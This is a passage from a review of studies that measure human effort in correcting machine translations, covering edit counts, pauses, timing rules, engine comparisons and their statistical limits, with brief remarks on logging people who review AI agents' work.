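Lacruz and colleagues compared pauses, edits and ratings for the same people. Five students on a translation master's course in the US each corrected 90 segments of Spanish talks that had been machine-translated into English, and rated how suitable each segment had been for editing. The pause-to-word ratio correlated at 0.75 with HTER and at –0.71 with the ratings, where a high rating meant a good draft. HTER and the ratings correlated at –0.77.

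These strong correlations don't show that edit counts measure thought. Each edit interrupts the text and may add a pause, so the number of pauses partly reflects the number of edits. The ratings also correlated slightly more strongly with edits than with pauses.

Two experienced translation graders also classified the errors the students had corrected as mechanical or transfer errors. Fixing a transfer error, such as "Helen Monica helps", requires the source text, unlike fixing a mechanical error such as "he drink".

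| Errors per word | Correlation with pauses per word | Correlation with HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer errors | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mechanical errors | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Mistranslation | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Omission or addition | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Syntax | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Punctuation | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Word form | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| **All corrected errors** | **0.65** | **0.62** |

Errors that send the editor back to the source are more closely tied to pausing than other errors, as the researchers predicted. But the total number of corrected errors tracks pausing better than any single category does. With only five students, one person's habits could shift the figures noticeably.

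Koponen (2012), in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, looked for sentences where the amount of editing didn't match translators' estimates. Three professional translators had estimated how much of each English–Spanish news sentence's draft would need editing. For 37 sentences, they thought at least half the text needed changing, but an editor changed no more than a third. For another 35, they expected little editing and the editor did a lot. Koponen compared each set with sentences that had similar edit rates but the opposite kind of rating.

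The lightly edited sentences with bad ratings were about twice as long as those with good ratings, averaging 40 words and punctuation marks against 19. Editors had changed a similar share of the words in both groups, but had moved more of them in the badly rated group (24% against 15%). Within this comparison, ratings got worse with length (a correlation of –0.51) and with the share of words moved two or more places (–0.53). The kinds of word changes were not clearly related to the ratings.

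Among heavily edited sentences, ratings were better when more of the edits only changed a word's form (0.36). This fits the coffee example, where changing an ending counts as a full edit but people don't regard it as much work. Ratings were slightly worse when more of the edits substituted a different word (–0.25).

Koponen suggests that long sentences make it hard to see what needs changing and to plan the repair. The translators may also have overestimated how much editing a long, jumbled sentence needed. They were predicting edits rather than reporting strain, and Koponen had chosen the sentences because they were extreme. Her correlations therefore help explain the disagreements but don't show how common they are.

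Even when the measures agree, more effort doesn't necessarily lead to a better result. Vieira (2015) found that sentences with more changes generally ended up more fluent, while those that took more mental effort tended to end up less fluent and less accurate. One explanation is that some sentences are so hard that they take a lot of thought and still come out wrong.

### Which errors drive which measure

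Comparing effort measures with one another is somewhat circular, because nobody has a true value of mental effort to check them against. *The Impact of Machine Translation Error Types on Post-Editing Effort Indicators* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2015) instead compares effort measures with the errors in the drafts. Ten translation students corrected Dutch machine translations of English newspaper articles while software logged their keystrokes and a camera tracked their eyes. The analysis covers 317 corrected segments.

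Two of the researchers had marked every error in the drafts and weighted it from zero to four by severity. Drafts with more error weight per word took more time, more fixations and slightly longer fixations. The researchers then looked for the error types that best predicted each measure.

| Measure | Error types that predicted it |
|---|---|
| Time per word | Coherence, sentence structure |
| Fixations per word | Coherence |
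| Average fixation length | Mistranslation |
| Pause ratio | Word order, missing or superfluous words |
| Average pause ratio | Mistranslation, sentence structure, word order |
| Bursts of typing per word | Mistranslation, sentence structure, word order, missing or superfluous words |

The effects on time are large enough to matter. Daems and colleagues estimate that a structural error, which has a weight of three, adds about 24 seconds to a sentence, though with a wide margin of error. Coherence problems, such as a sentence that contradicts itself, make editors look back and forth across the text, so one would expect more fixations. But an extra point of error weight per word lengthened the average fixation by only 12 milliseconds, which they suspect is too little to be useful in practice.

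The pause ratio fell as errors increased, the opposite of what O'Brien had expected. Daems and colleagues think this is because editors notice word-order and grammar errors quickly and fix them at once, so they spend more of their time typing. For the same reason, the coffee sentence has a lower pause ratio than the one about Helen and Monica.

These links between error types and measures are tentative. A stepwise procedure chose predictors for each of six measures from 13 error types, and with that many combinations, some of the links could be due to chance.

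The study also appears to contradict Lacruz and colleagues. Errors that made the Dutch read badly predicted every measure of effort, while errors of meaning did not improve the predictions further. The two studies define their categories differently, and the Dutch drafts had far fewer errors of meaning (86, against 201 of the other kind). It could matter more that Lacruz and colleagues counted only the errors that editors had corrected, while Daems and colleagues counted every error in the draft. A mistranslation that nobody noticed would be missing from the Lacruz study, but would be counted in the Daems study and appear to have taken no effort.

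### Logging someone who checks an agent's work

Several of these measures would be easy to record for a person reviewing a pull request or a long report, but the pause ratios would be hard to interpret. A reviewer who reads for 20 minutes and approves the work without typing has made one long pause. That gives the lowest possible pause-to-word ratio and the highest possible average pause ratio, so by both measures the review took almost no thought. If the reviewer writes instructions for the agent instead of editing its work, the pauses mostly reflect how hard the message was to write. Some pauses will be time spent waiting for tests to run.

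Krings's count of attention shifts may be more useful here. A reviewer has to compare the agent's work with the original request, the surrounding files and the test results, and software can log many of these shifts. Inputlog, one of the programs Daems and colleagues used, already records when a person opens another application and what they type there. A high count could still reflect poor layout rather than errors.

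Eye tracking could show which parts of a change a reviewer never looked at, which a keystroke log can't. But showing one passage at a time and banning outside sources, as Vieira did, would remove much of what makes reviewing difficult. Effort ratings need no equipment, and asking for one after each file instead of once at the end would rely less on memory and let researchers compare how hard each file felt with how long it was open.

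Edit logs work for AI-written documents when people correct the text themselves, as in the 2026 study of scientific abstracts mentioned earlier. A reviewer who mainly reads and then accepts, rejects or asks for changes makes few edits, so most of the evidence of their effort would be how long they took and where they looked.

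## Measuring time: controlled trials and 90 million words of paid work

Correction time includes the reading, checking and research that an edit count misses, but also much that is unrelated to the draft.

### What the clock includes

Researchers use different rules for when to stop the timer. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the records of a translation agency whose software calculates speed by dividing the number of source words by the time a person spends in its editing tool. If the person does nothing in the tool for more than two minutes, the software excludes the whole gap. This removes coffee breaks, but also any long stretch spent reading the client's instructions or researching a term.

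*DivEMT* (2022), a comparison of post-editing in six languages, timed translators only while they had a sentence open for editing. It instructed them to close the sentence before doing anything unrelated, and not to start thinking about a sentence before opening it. *Assessing Post-Editing Efficiency in a Realistic Translation Environment* (Läubli, Fishel and colleagues, 2013) measured time from screen recordings, which let people work in ordinary translation software.

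Suppose an editor spends ten minutes correcting 200 words, five minutes reading the client's style guide and ten minutes on the phone. Counting all 25 minutes gives a speed of 480 words an hour. Leaving out the phone call gives 800, and the agency's two-minute rule, which also leaves out the reading, gives 1,200. The same rule would be worse for someone reviewing an agent's pull request, because it could leave out most of the reading time.

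### The from-scratch baseline

We can learn little about a draft from even an accurate correction time until we know how long the task takes without a draft. In *DivEMT*, correcting Google Translate's output roughly doubled the Italian translators' speed, from 8.8 source words a minute without a draft to 18.6, but raised the Turkish translators' speed much less, from 17.9 to 25.5. Comparing only the correction speeds would make the Turkish drafts look better.

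Researchers express this comparison in two ways:

*Speed gain = (speed with a draft ÷ speed without one) − 1*

*Time saved = 1 − (time with a draft ÷ time without one)*

Someone who goes from 500 to 1,000 words an hour works 100% faster but saves 50% of the time. Terribile found that post-editing was 66% faster on average and calls this "time-savings of 66%", but a 66% gain in speed saves only about 40% of the time.

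The baseline also depends on which tools people can use without a draft, and a draft will generally look more useful against a blank page than against a translator's normal tools. Läubli and colleagues had six translation students translate German car-marketing texts into French, half of them with machine drafts. With or without a draft, the students could use a list of terms and a translation memory, which is a database that suggests earlier translations of similar sentences. The drafts cut the time per text by 17.4%, whereas earlier studies had reported savings of around 40%. Läubli and colleagues think the extra tools explain much of the difference, because the tools mainly helped the students when they had no draft. However, the students were also less experienced than the professionals in some of the other studies, and the saving varied by text, from 31% for a set of presentation slides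 to nothing for a company portrait.

### A randomised trial in three languages

Green, Heer and Manning (2013) ran the best-known controlled trial, reported in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. They hired 48 freelance translators online, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Everyone translated the same 27 English sentences, taken from Wikipedia articles on the 1896 Olympics, the Japanese flag, schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem. The translators started some sentences from an empty text box and others from a Google Translate draft, which they could edit, submit unchanged or delete.

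The researchers randomised which sentences came with drafts, and whether a translator started with or without them. Each translator worked in both conditions but saw each sentence only once. If a translator went three minutes without typing, the software submitted whatever they had written. Translators couldn't see the whole document or return to a sentence later, so the times leave out the final read-through that a paid job normally includes.

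Comparing average times would mix the effect of the drafts with differences between people and sentences. Green and colleagues separated them with a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is:

*log(time) = overall average + effect of having a draft + this translator's usual pace + this sentence's difficulty + how much drafts help this translator + how much this sentence's draft helps + unexplained variation*

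The logarithm keeps a few very long times from dominating the result, and it turns the effect of a draft into a percentage. An effect of −0.2, for example, would mean about 18% less time for slow and fast translators alike. The model treats the translators and sentences as samples from larger populations, so it tests whether drafts would help translators in general, not just these 48.

Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages. The paper reports significance tests but not percentages, so it supports the claim that drafts saved time but not an estimate of how much. It also states that six of the 16 German translators were faster on average without drafts, but that remark accompanies a chart of quality rankings, so it may mean that their unaided translations were better.

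Crowd workers judged quality by comparing every pair of translations of each sentence. They ranked the post-edited versions higher in all three languages, though the effect was weaker in German, so the translators don't seem to have saved time by handing in worse work. However, crowd raters in WMT's 2020 evaluation apparently favoured literal translations, and the same preference could have helped the post-edited versions here if they followed the English more closely.

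Green and colleagues also tested for priming, the draft's influence on what the translator writes. They measured the edit distance from Google's draft to every final translation, including those by people who never saw the draft. The post-edited translations were significantly closer to the draft than those written without it in all three languages. Some of that closeness is harmless, since translators have no reason to retype an acceptable sentence, but it means that a low edit count doesn't show how close the draft was to what they would have written on their own.

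### What 90 million words of commercial records add

Terribile's data cover ordinary paid work at the agency TranslateMedia from January 2019 to June 2021. Across 11 language pairs, 879 linguists translated about 66 million words without machine drafts and post-edited about 24 million. Most of the texts were marketing material. Both kinds of job used translation memories, and a second linguist revised every text.

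Post-editing was 66% faster on average, but 130% faster for English–French and 7% slower for English–Swedish. The speeds of individual jobs with and without machine drafts overlapped a great deal. The middle half of jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words an hour with drafts and at 330 to 820 without.

Averages can mislead even within one language pair. English–Polish post-editing looked 18% faster than translating from scratch, but one job had a recorded speed of 9,721 words an hour. Terribile calculates that someone reading at the top of the normal range could read the source and the translation at about 9,900 words an hour without correcting anything. This post-editor had changed about a fifth of the text, so the record was almost certainly wrong. After Terribile excluded statistical outliers, which made up 11% of the Polish post-editing jobs, post-editing was 4% slower.

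Terribile concludes that post-editing reduced speed in 89% of the Polish jobs, but the figures show only that the average speed over those 89% was lower. Speeds were practically the same for the middle half of all Polish jobs, at 290 to 860 words an hour with machine drafts and 270 to 870 without. Nobody did the same job both ways, so the records can't show how often a draft sped up the work.

Averaging speeds can also exaggerate efficiency. If one 1,000-word job is done at 500 words an hour and another of the same length at 2,000, the average of the two speeds is 1,250. But the two jobs together take two and a half hours, so the overall speed is only 800 words an hour.

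The larger problem is that managers did not assign jobs at random. They chose post-editing for texts and languages where they expected it to work, and those texts were typically well structured and repetitive. Only 22% of the linguists who translated from scratch also did post-editing, so the two groups of linguists differed too.

The revision stage gives a rough idea of how much of the 66% gain could come from the choice of texts. Revisers were supposed to apply the same standard to every text, yet they worked 38% faster on post-edited ones. Terribile suggests that these texts may have been easier or better translated, or that some revisers took post-editing less seriously and checked it less carefully. Under the extreme assumption that easier texts explain the whole 38% and sped up the first stage by the same proportion, post-editing itself would account for a gain of only about 20% (1.66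 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.20).

Pay also affects the comparison, because agencies generally pay freelancers by the text rather than by the hour. Someone who finishes sooner earns more per hour, whether the draft was good or the checking was poor. Some agencies tie pay to edit distance instead. Terribile argues against this because edit distance is too weakly related to time. In these records, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between speed and the share of the machine's text that editors changed was −0.37. Ignoring ties, this means that the more heavily edited of two jobs was also the slower one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Including edits to translation-memory matches and repeated sentences lowers that to about 60%. Paying by edit distance would also reward unnecessary edits.

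### The same sentences in six languages

In *DivEMT*, eighteen professional translators, three for each language, worked on the same English documents, so the choice of texts could not skew the comparison. For each document, one translator in each language worked from scratch, another corrected Google's draft and the third corrected a draft from mBART-50, an open multilingual model. The translators switched roles from document to document. The researchers paid them the full rate for every word, whether or not they started from a draft.

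| Language | From scratch (words per minute) | With Google's draft | With mBART-50's draft | Gain, Google | Gain, mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 84% | 10% |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 96% | 95% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 34% | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 71% | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 32% | 23% |

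The published gains differ from the ratios of the published speeds, presumably because the researchers averaged the two in different ways. For Arabic with Google's drafts, the speeds imply a gain of 66%, but the published gain is 84%. Drafts helped in every language, but by very different amounts. mBART-50 had similar amounts of training data for all six languages, yet its drafts nearly doubled speed in Italian and barely changed it in Arabic. The gains tended to be smaller for languages less related to English or with more complex word forms.

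With three translators per language, it is hard to separate the effect of the language from that of the individual translators. The Turkish translators were twice as fast from scratch as the Italian and Ukrainian ones, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference by the languages themselves. These three translators may just have been faster workers.

### How much people differ

Individual differences were even larger in an experiment with English–Hindi translators. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) found that drafts raised the average speed from 359 to 979 words an hour, cutting the time needed by 63%. But one of the nine translators in the analysis was 7% slower with drafts, while another was 411% faster.

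Skill probably explains some of this variation. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 language models or without one. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made the work 12.3% faster, although the next section covers a trial in which better engines brought little gain in speed. The gains in Merali's experiment were four times larger for lower-skilled translators, so the same improvement in a model could look large or small depending on who tests it.

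Whether machine drafts make linguists' working speeds more alike depends on the unit of measurement. In Terribile's records, the middle half of linguists' average speeds spanned 616 words an hour with drafts and 394 without, so drafts seemed to widen the differences. In hours per 1,000 words, the middle half spanned 1.27 with drafts and 1.62 without, so the differences seemed to narrow. Both can happen even if drafts cut everyone's time by the same proportion. Suppose one translator needs four hours for 1,000 words and another needs one. If drafts halve both times, the gap in time shrinks from three hours to one and a half, but the gap in speed grows from 750 words an hour to 1,500.

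People are also poor judges of their own speed. In *DivEMT*, four of the 18 translators thought post-editing had slowed them down, although it had made all of them faster. Five of the six students in the experiment by Läubli and colleagues said the drafts were not useful. One translator in the study by Green and colleagues, not knowing the drafts came from Google, called them "far better than the ones of Google". Asking people whether a tool saved them time therefore can't replace timing them. The same issue arises in the trials with software developers described in a later section.

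### Predicting correction time for grammar tools

*Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to programs that correct English grammar. Eight professional editors corrected 5,789 sentences in three versions: the original and the output of two tools. A different editor handled each version of a sentence. Editors spent an average of 31.2 seconds on an original sentence, and 26.8 and 27.5 seconds on the tools' versions. Each tool therefore saved about four seconds per sentence, or 12–14%.

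Timing editors on every new tool would be expensive, so Vadehra and colleagues trained a formula to predict the time from sentence length, the number of edited words, the types of edit and whether the sentence needed correcting at all. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the real times, so they explained about a third of the variation. The average error was 19 seconds, which is large for sentences that usually take about half a minute. The number of edited words alone had a correlation of 0.52, so the other information added little. Among the types of edit, rewording and punctuation had the largest effects on the predicted time.

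The researchers then ranked grammar tools using the formula and, separately, a plain count of word edits, and compared both results with existing human rankings. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with the human rankings, because output from better tools should take less time and fewer edits to correct.

| Systems in the human ranking | Predicted time | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
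| 6 tools, exam texts | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 6 tools, Wikipedia edits | −0.71 | −0.93 |
| 12 older tools, 2014 test set | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 15 newer systems, 2014 test set | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same without 3 outliers | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Predicted time matched the human order as well as word edits did in three of the five comparisons, and less well in the other two. Vadehra and colleagues don't directly compare the rankings by predicted time and by word edits, but the matching correlations suggest that they mostly agree. This is unsurprising, since the formula relies so heavily on edits.

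The formula also gave some absurd results. In the list with the 12 older tools, the uncorrected original text came first, although people had ranked it 11th out of 13. In the list of newer systems, GPT-3.5 came second in the human ranking and 14th out of 15 by predicted time. The formula counted edits against fixed reference corrections, not against a correction of each tool's own output, so it penalised tools for rewriting sentences well. TER has the same weakness in translation. The scores are in seconds, but nobody had timed an editor correcting the output of these systems.

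### Hurried editors and accepted drafts

Measured times include the time people spend checking sentences they don't edit. In *DivEMT*, these were about a quarter of Google's sentences in Dutch and Italian. Timing can also show that someone didn't check a text properly, if they approved it faster than they could have read it.

Random assignment and a from-scratch baseline correct for many of the distortions in time measurements. Skilled translators and difficult sentences appear in both conditions, and interruptions should roughly even out over enough sentences. Deadlines and piece rates are harder to correct for because they can affect the two conditions differently. A hurried translator working from scratch still has to write every sentence, but a hurried post-editor can accept a draft without reading it. Time pressure can therefore make drafts seem to save more time than they would if people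 checked them properly.

In the English–Hindi experiment, translators received the same pay with and without drafts, and an on-screen timer encouraged them to stay focused. Four of them left at most 3% of the drafts untouched, and their speed gains ranged from −7% to 105%. The other five left 16–25% untouched and gained between 169% and 411%. These five may have been better at recognising good drafts, or they may have checked less. Ahsan and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between post-edited and unaided translations, but they compared only 47 pairs, too few to judge individual translators. The study excluded a tenth translator, who accepted 68% of the drafts unchanged and might have seemed the most productive post-editor to a company that logged only time.

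## Thirteen engines compared: fewer edits without less time

If correction time measures quality, people should spend less time correcting machine translations as the translations improve. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found this trend with an older type of translation system, or engine. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) didn't find it with newer engines. Their post-editors changed less of the better drafts but didn't finish them any sooner.

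### The trend with older engines

Sanchez-Torron and Koehn built nine statistical English–Spanish engines, which assemble translations from phrases in earlier translations. They trained the best engine on 14.7 million sentence pairs and halved the training data for each successive engine, down to 57,000 pairs for the weakest. Nine professional translators corrected drafts of the same four news texts. The drafts mixed output from all the engines, so that each translator corrected roughly the same amount of text from each one.

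The researchers rated the engines with BLEU, which scores a draft from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a reference translation. The engines scored between 24.9 and 30.4. Translators spent 5.03 seconds per word on the weakest engine's drafts and 4.06 on the best engine's. The fitted line shows a saving of 0.16 seconds per word for each BLEU point, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.21.

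The translators differed from each other much more than the engines did, averaging between 2.86 and 6.36 seconds per word. Two had almost the same HTER, about 50%, but one took twice as long. The slower one also inserted and deleted text more than twice as often, apparently rewriting passages several times. These differences didn't hide the trend because every translator worked with every engine, so a slow translator raised all nine averages by a similar amount.

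### How the newer study mixed documents, editors and engines

Zouhar and colleagues tested neural engines, which had replaced statistical ones at most translation companies by then. Ten of the 13 were snapshots of one English–Czech engine, saved at different points in its training and labelled M01 to M10. M11 was a related engine that translated whole documents instead of isolated sentences, and the last two were Google's and Microsoft's. The 13 engines' BLEU scores ranged from 25.4 to 37.6, mostly in the upper half of that range. The researchers wanted to imitate the choice a company usually faces between several engines of similar quality.

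The text consisted of 99 English segments, averaging 25 words, from eight documents: news, a lease, an audit report, and technical documentation. Each document came in 15 versions: 13 machine drafts, an existing human translation, and an empty draft for translating from scratch. Fifteen professional post-editors each received all eight documents, each in a different version. They knew that a draft might be human or machine work, but the drafts were not labeled.

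Every engine therefore translated the same text, so differences in difficulty between documents cancel out. Differences between post-editors still affect the comparison, because only eight of the 15 worked on any one engine's drafts, and only one person edited each engine's version of a document. If a slow post-editor happened to get M06's version of the long lease, M06's average time would rise even if its draft was no worse than the others. In the older experiment, the same person would have raised every engine's average.

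Breaks also made the timings less reliable. The software recorded thinking time, from when the cursor entered a segment until the first change, and total time, until the post-editor confirmed the segment. Zouhar and colleagues had asked post-editors to rest only between documents, but some records were clearly wrong, with a maximum of 1,482 seconds per word. The researchers therefore capped thinking time at ten seconds per word and left the rest of the time as recorded. If someone spent ten minutes on a 25-word segment before typing, the cap would reduce their thinking time from 24 seconds per word to ten, but the remaining 250 seconds could still include a four-minute coffee break. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of filter significantly affects the results.

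### Edits fell, but time followed no pattern

They measured editing by comparing each draft with its corrected version using ChrF, which resembles BLEU but counts short runs of characters instead of words. A ChrF of 1 means the post-editor changed nothing. The table shows seven of the 13 engines, along with the human translation and the empty draft, from fastest to slowest.

| Draft | BLEU | Similarity to corrected version (ChrF) | Seconds per word |
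|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.52 |
| M01 | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| None (from scratch) | – | – | 6.00 |
| Microsoft | 33.1 | 0.74 | 6.02 |
| M10 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 6.45 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 |
| M06 | 35.7 | 0.77 | 8.25 |

Post-editors kept more of the drafts from better engines. Across the 13 engines, the published averages for BLEU and similarity correlate at 0.92, and still at 0.78 without M01, by far the weakest engine. BLEU and time correlate at only 0.12. M01's drafts needed the most editing, yet they took less time to correct than those of eight better engines. For six engines, correcting the draft took longer than translating from scratch.

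The comparison between M06 and M08 suggests that much of this variation has little to do with the drafts. Both are snapshots of the same engine from late in its training, and post-editors changed their drafts by the same amount, but M06's drafts took twice as long to edit. Each average depends on just eight people working on one document each, so the difference could be due to chance. The published margins of error, less than half a second for both, probably don't allow for how much those people differ.

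Zouhar and colleagues also fitted lines to the times, as the older study did. Across all 13 engines, each extra BLEU point added 0.044 seconds per word. Across what they call the top eight, each extra point saved 0.514 seconds per word. They warn against taking the second figure as evidence that improving a good engine speeds up editing.

The warning is justified because removing a single engine can change the sign of either slope. Without M01, the overall slope goes from +0.044 to about –0.02. The published averages give a slope of –0.514 only for the top seven engines, which all score within two BLEU points of each other. Adding the eighth-best engine shrinks the saving to about 0.20 seconds, while dropping M06 from the seven turns it into an increase of 1.4 seconds.

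### What the missing trend means

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the link between quality and editing time is "weak and not straightforward" for neural engines. They advise companies not to expect small gains in automatic scores to cut editing times significantly. The advice is sound, since a company probably couldn't detect the benefit of a small improvement in a trial of this size. But the data don't show that the link is weaker than it was for the older engines.

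A 95% confidence interval for the overall slope, calculated from the 13 averages, runs from –0.20 to +0.29 seconds per word. That range includes both zero and the older study's –0.16. If the true saving were 0.16 seconds per word, an experiment with this much scatter would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant trend. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly four times as much data, with more post-editors as well as more documents.

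In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) discuss the same problem in their own results. In one of their texts, translators found omissions in one of 150 human-translated segments and five of 150 machine-translated ones. This fivefold difference wasn't statistically significant. They explain that either there is no real difference or the sample was too small to detect one.

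Studies that compare engines further apart in quality do find a saving. The two engines in *DivEMT* differed by 6.5 to 17 BLEU points, depending on the language, and translators corrected the better one's drafts faster in all six languages. They saved 0.03 to 0.14 seconds per word for each BLEU point. That is less than the 0.16 seconds in the older study, but it also fits within the interval for the 13 engines. On a 1,000-word text, 0.03 to 0.16 seconds per word would save between half a minute and just under three minutes per BLEU point.

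The language models in Merali's trial with 300 translators also varied widely, by a factor of more than 100 in training compute. Better models saved time and raised the translations' grades. But the translators could use the model however they liked, so some of the benefit may have come from asking it for help rather than from better drafts. In a later experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali found that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. The productivity gains were smaller for tasks where the AI had to use tools, as an agent does.

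Time will also probably fall more slowly than edits, because even a perfect draft takes time to check. The human translation took 3.17 seconds per word, more than half the average of 5.83 for the machine drafts. If that figure is typical, an engine as good as a professional translator would cut correction time by less than half. Neural drafts also tend to be fluent, which Zouhar and colleagues suggest can make errors harder to find.

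### Editing a good human translation

The post-editors also changed the professional human translation, leaving a similarity of 0.90 instead of 1. Some of those changes were probably corrections, because reviewers later found errors in the unedited translation. Still, the result shows that zero edits is an unrealistic target for an engine. The best engines scored 0.80, which is 0.20 below a perfect score but only 0.10 below the human translation.

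Fischer and Läubli tested this more directly at a multinational insurance company. They gave ten of its in-house translators German documents with translations. Professional translators had produced half of the translated segments, and an engine trained on the company's texts had produced the other half. Fischer and Läubli told the ten participants that everything was machine output and asked them to correct spelling and grammar but not style.

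| Language pair | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited | HTER, human | HTER, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 13% | 25% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| German–French | 28% | 38% | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| German–Italian | 27% | 20% | 3.7 | 3.8 |

In the French text, the translators edited the machine-translated segments only slightly more than the human-translated ones, making 8.0 edits per 100 words compared with 7.4. In Italian, they edited a larger share of the human segments than of the machine ones, though that difference could be due to chance. One translator mistook a person's translation for the machine's and complained that the machine had "overcorrected" the sentence.

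This baseline may be slightly too high, because mixing the two sources created problems that neither had alone. In the French text, for instance, the human and the machine used different terms for "sole proprietorship", and a translator flagged the inconsistency. The human translation was wrong, because the company's official terminology required the machine's term. But where there is no official term, an editor might change a correct term just to make the text consistent.

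The baseline also depends on who edits. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, two groups corrected French drafts of scientific abstracts from three engines:

| Group | DeepL | Systran | eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators and linguists (HTER) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Language-technology experts (HTER) | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.4 |

The experts and the translators ranked the engines in the same order, as did annotators who marked errors in a sample of the drafts. But the experts changed drafts from the best engine, DeepL, more than the translators changed drafts from the worst, eTranslation. If the experts had edited only DeepL's drafts and the translators only eTranslation's, eTranslation would have ranked above DeepL.

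Using a language model as the corrector would raise the baseline further. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52% of the segments they received, while language models asked to edit human drafts changed 87–99%. Because the models change human work so often, a high edit count for a machine draft would be weak evidence of poor quality.

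### Reviewing a draft instead of editing it

Zouhar and colleagues then passed the corrected documents to 17 professional reviewers who had not taken part in the first round. The reviewers had to fix only true errors, not matters of preference, and rate each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). They changed little, with an average similarity of 0.93 between the versions before and after review.

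The researchers also gave the reviewers two texts that had not been through the first round: M11's raw output and the unedited human translation. They told the reviewers that some texts might be unedited machine translation, but not which ones. This makes it possible to compare people asked to edit a text with people asked to review it.

| Text and task | Similarity before and after | Seconds per word |
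|---|---|---|
| M11's raw output, post-editing | 0.80 | 8.01 |
| M11's raw output, review | 0.92 | 3.96 |
| Human translation, post-editing | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| Human translation, review | 0.87 | 5.31 |

The reviewers' changes make M11 look much better than the post-editors' changes do, and even better than the human translation. But the reviewers did notice errors in its raw output, with severity ratings that totaled 0.83 per sentence on average, compared with 0.28 for the version that post-editors had already corrected. The reviewers apparently fixed the errors with small changes, whereas the post-editors also reworded more of the text.

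We can't tell which group changed the right amount, because nobody checked the reviewers' final versions. Reviewing M11's raw output took 3.96 seconds per word, while post-editing it and then reviewing the result took 10.35. Skipping post-editing would save over 60% of the time, but a reviewer working alone might miss errors that post-editing would have caught.

The different instructions could plausibly explain the gap between post-editors and reviewers on M11's drafts, but the human translation doesn't fit the pattern. Reviewers changed it slightly more than post-editors did and spent longer on it. Different people did the two tasks, so individual habits may explain part of both results.

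Other evidence suggests that calling the task "revision" doesn't by itself make people edit less. *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student* (Li and Daems, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Daems and Macken misled professional translators about where a text came from. The translators made the most changes to machine translations they believed were human, and those texts also improved the most. Zouhar's reviewers, by contrast, were explicitly told not to make changes based on preference and knew a text might be raw machine output.

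Li and Daems then asked 16 translation students to guess whether a person or a machine had translated a text before they revised it. Only one of the eight students who received the machine-translated news text thought a person had translated it, so the study can't show much about how that belief affected their editing. It does show that instructions don't reliably prevent unnecessary edits, because the students made many changes to passages without errors even though the guidelines told them to keep as much of the translation as possible.

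The same distinction matters for code. A developer who reviews an agent's pull request may ask only for the changes needed to merge it, while one who takes over the code may rewrite whatever they would have written differently. Their edit counts wouldn't be comparable, even for the same code.

A second round can also reveal problems the first one missed. When errors were marked after correction in the older study, 24% of the weakest engine's sentences fell below the quality threshold, compared with 11% of the best engine's. Zouhar and colleagues found no significant relationship between an engine's BLEU score and the severity of the errors left after post-editing. The post-editors may have brought the drafts to a similar standard, or the sample may again have been too small to show a difference. Severity depended more on the type of text, with averages ranging from 0.26 per sentence in the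 lease to 0.74 in the news.

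## The same draft, edited differently: highlights and editors

The studies of engines gave people different drafts and tried to keep everything else equal. Other experiments gave everyone the same draft and varied the editor or what the editor saw on screen, so the draft can't explain any difference in the edits.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlighting suspect words helps translators correct a draft. One of the English sentences was "why is it that people jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps?" The machine's Italian draft means roughly that people "have to make one more jump". Four professionals corrected it, each seeing different highlights. One replaced "jump" with "step", which counts as one word edit. Two others also changed the verb, making four word edits each. The fourth made six, using an Italian idiom about turning somersaults that means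 going to great lengths. This is arguably the best translation of the four.

### Four screens for one draft

The experiment involved 42 professionals, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three people first edited the drafts to show where the problems were, 12 others then edited the same drafts, and six marked errors afterwards. The material was 413 segments of medical abstracts and social media posts, 325 of them in the main task.

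The 24 main editors were split across four conditions, with three people per condition in each language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw human highlights, which marked text that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. The third saw detector highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked. The fourth saw uncertainty highlights, which marked words where the translation engine's probabilities varied most across ten runs with random parts of the network switched off.

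Sarti and colleagues timed the editors on a warm-up task, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor to each condition. This balanced the conditions for editing speed, but not for how much of the text each editor likes to change.

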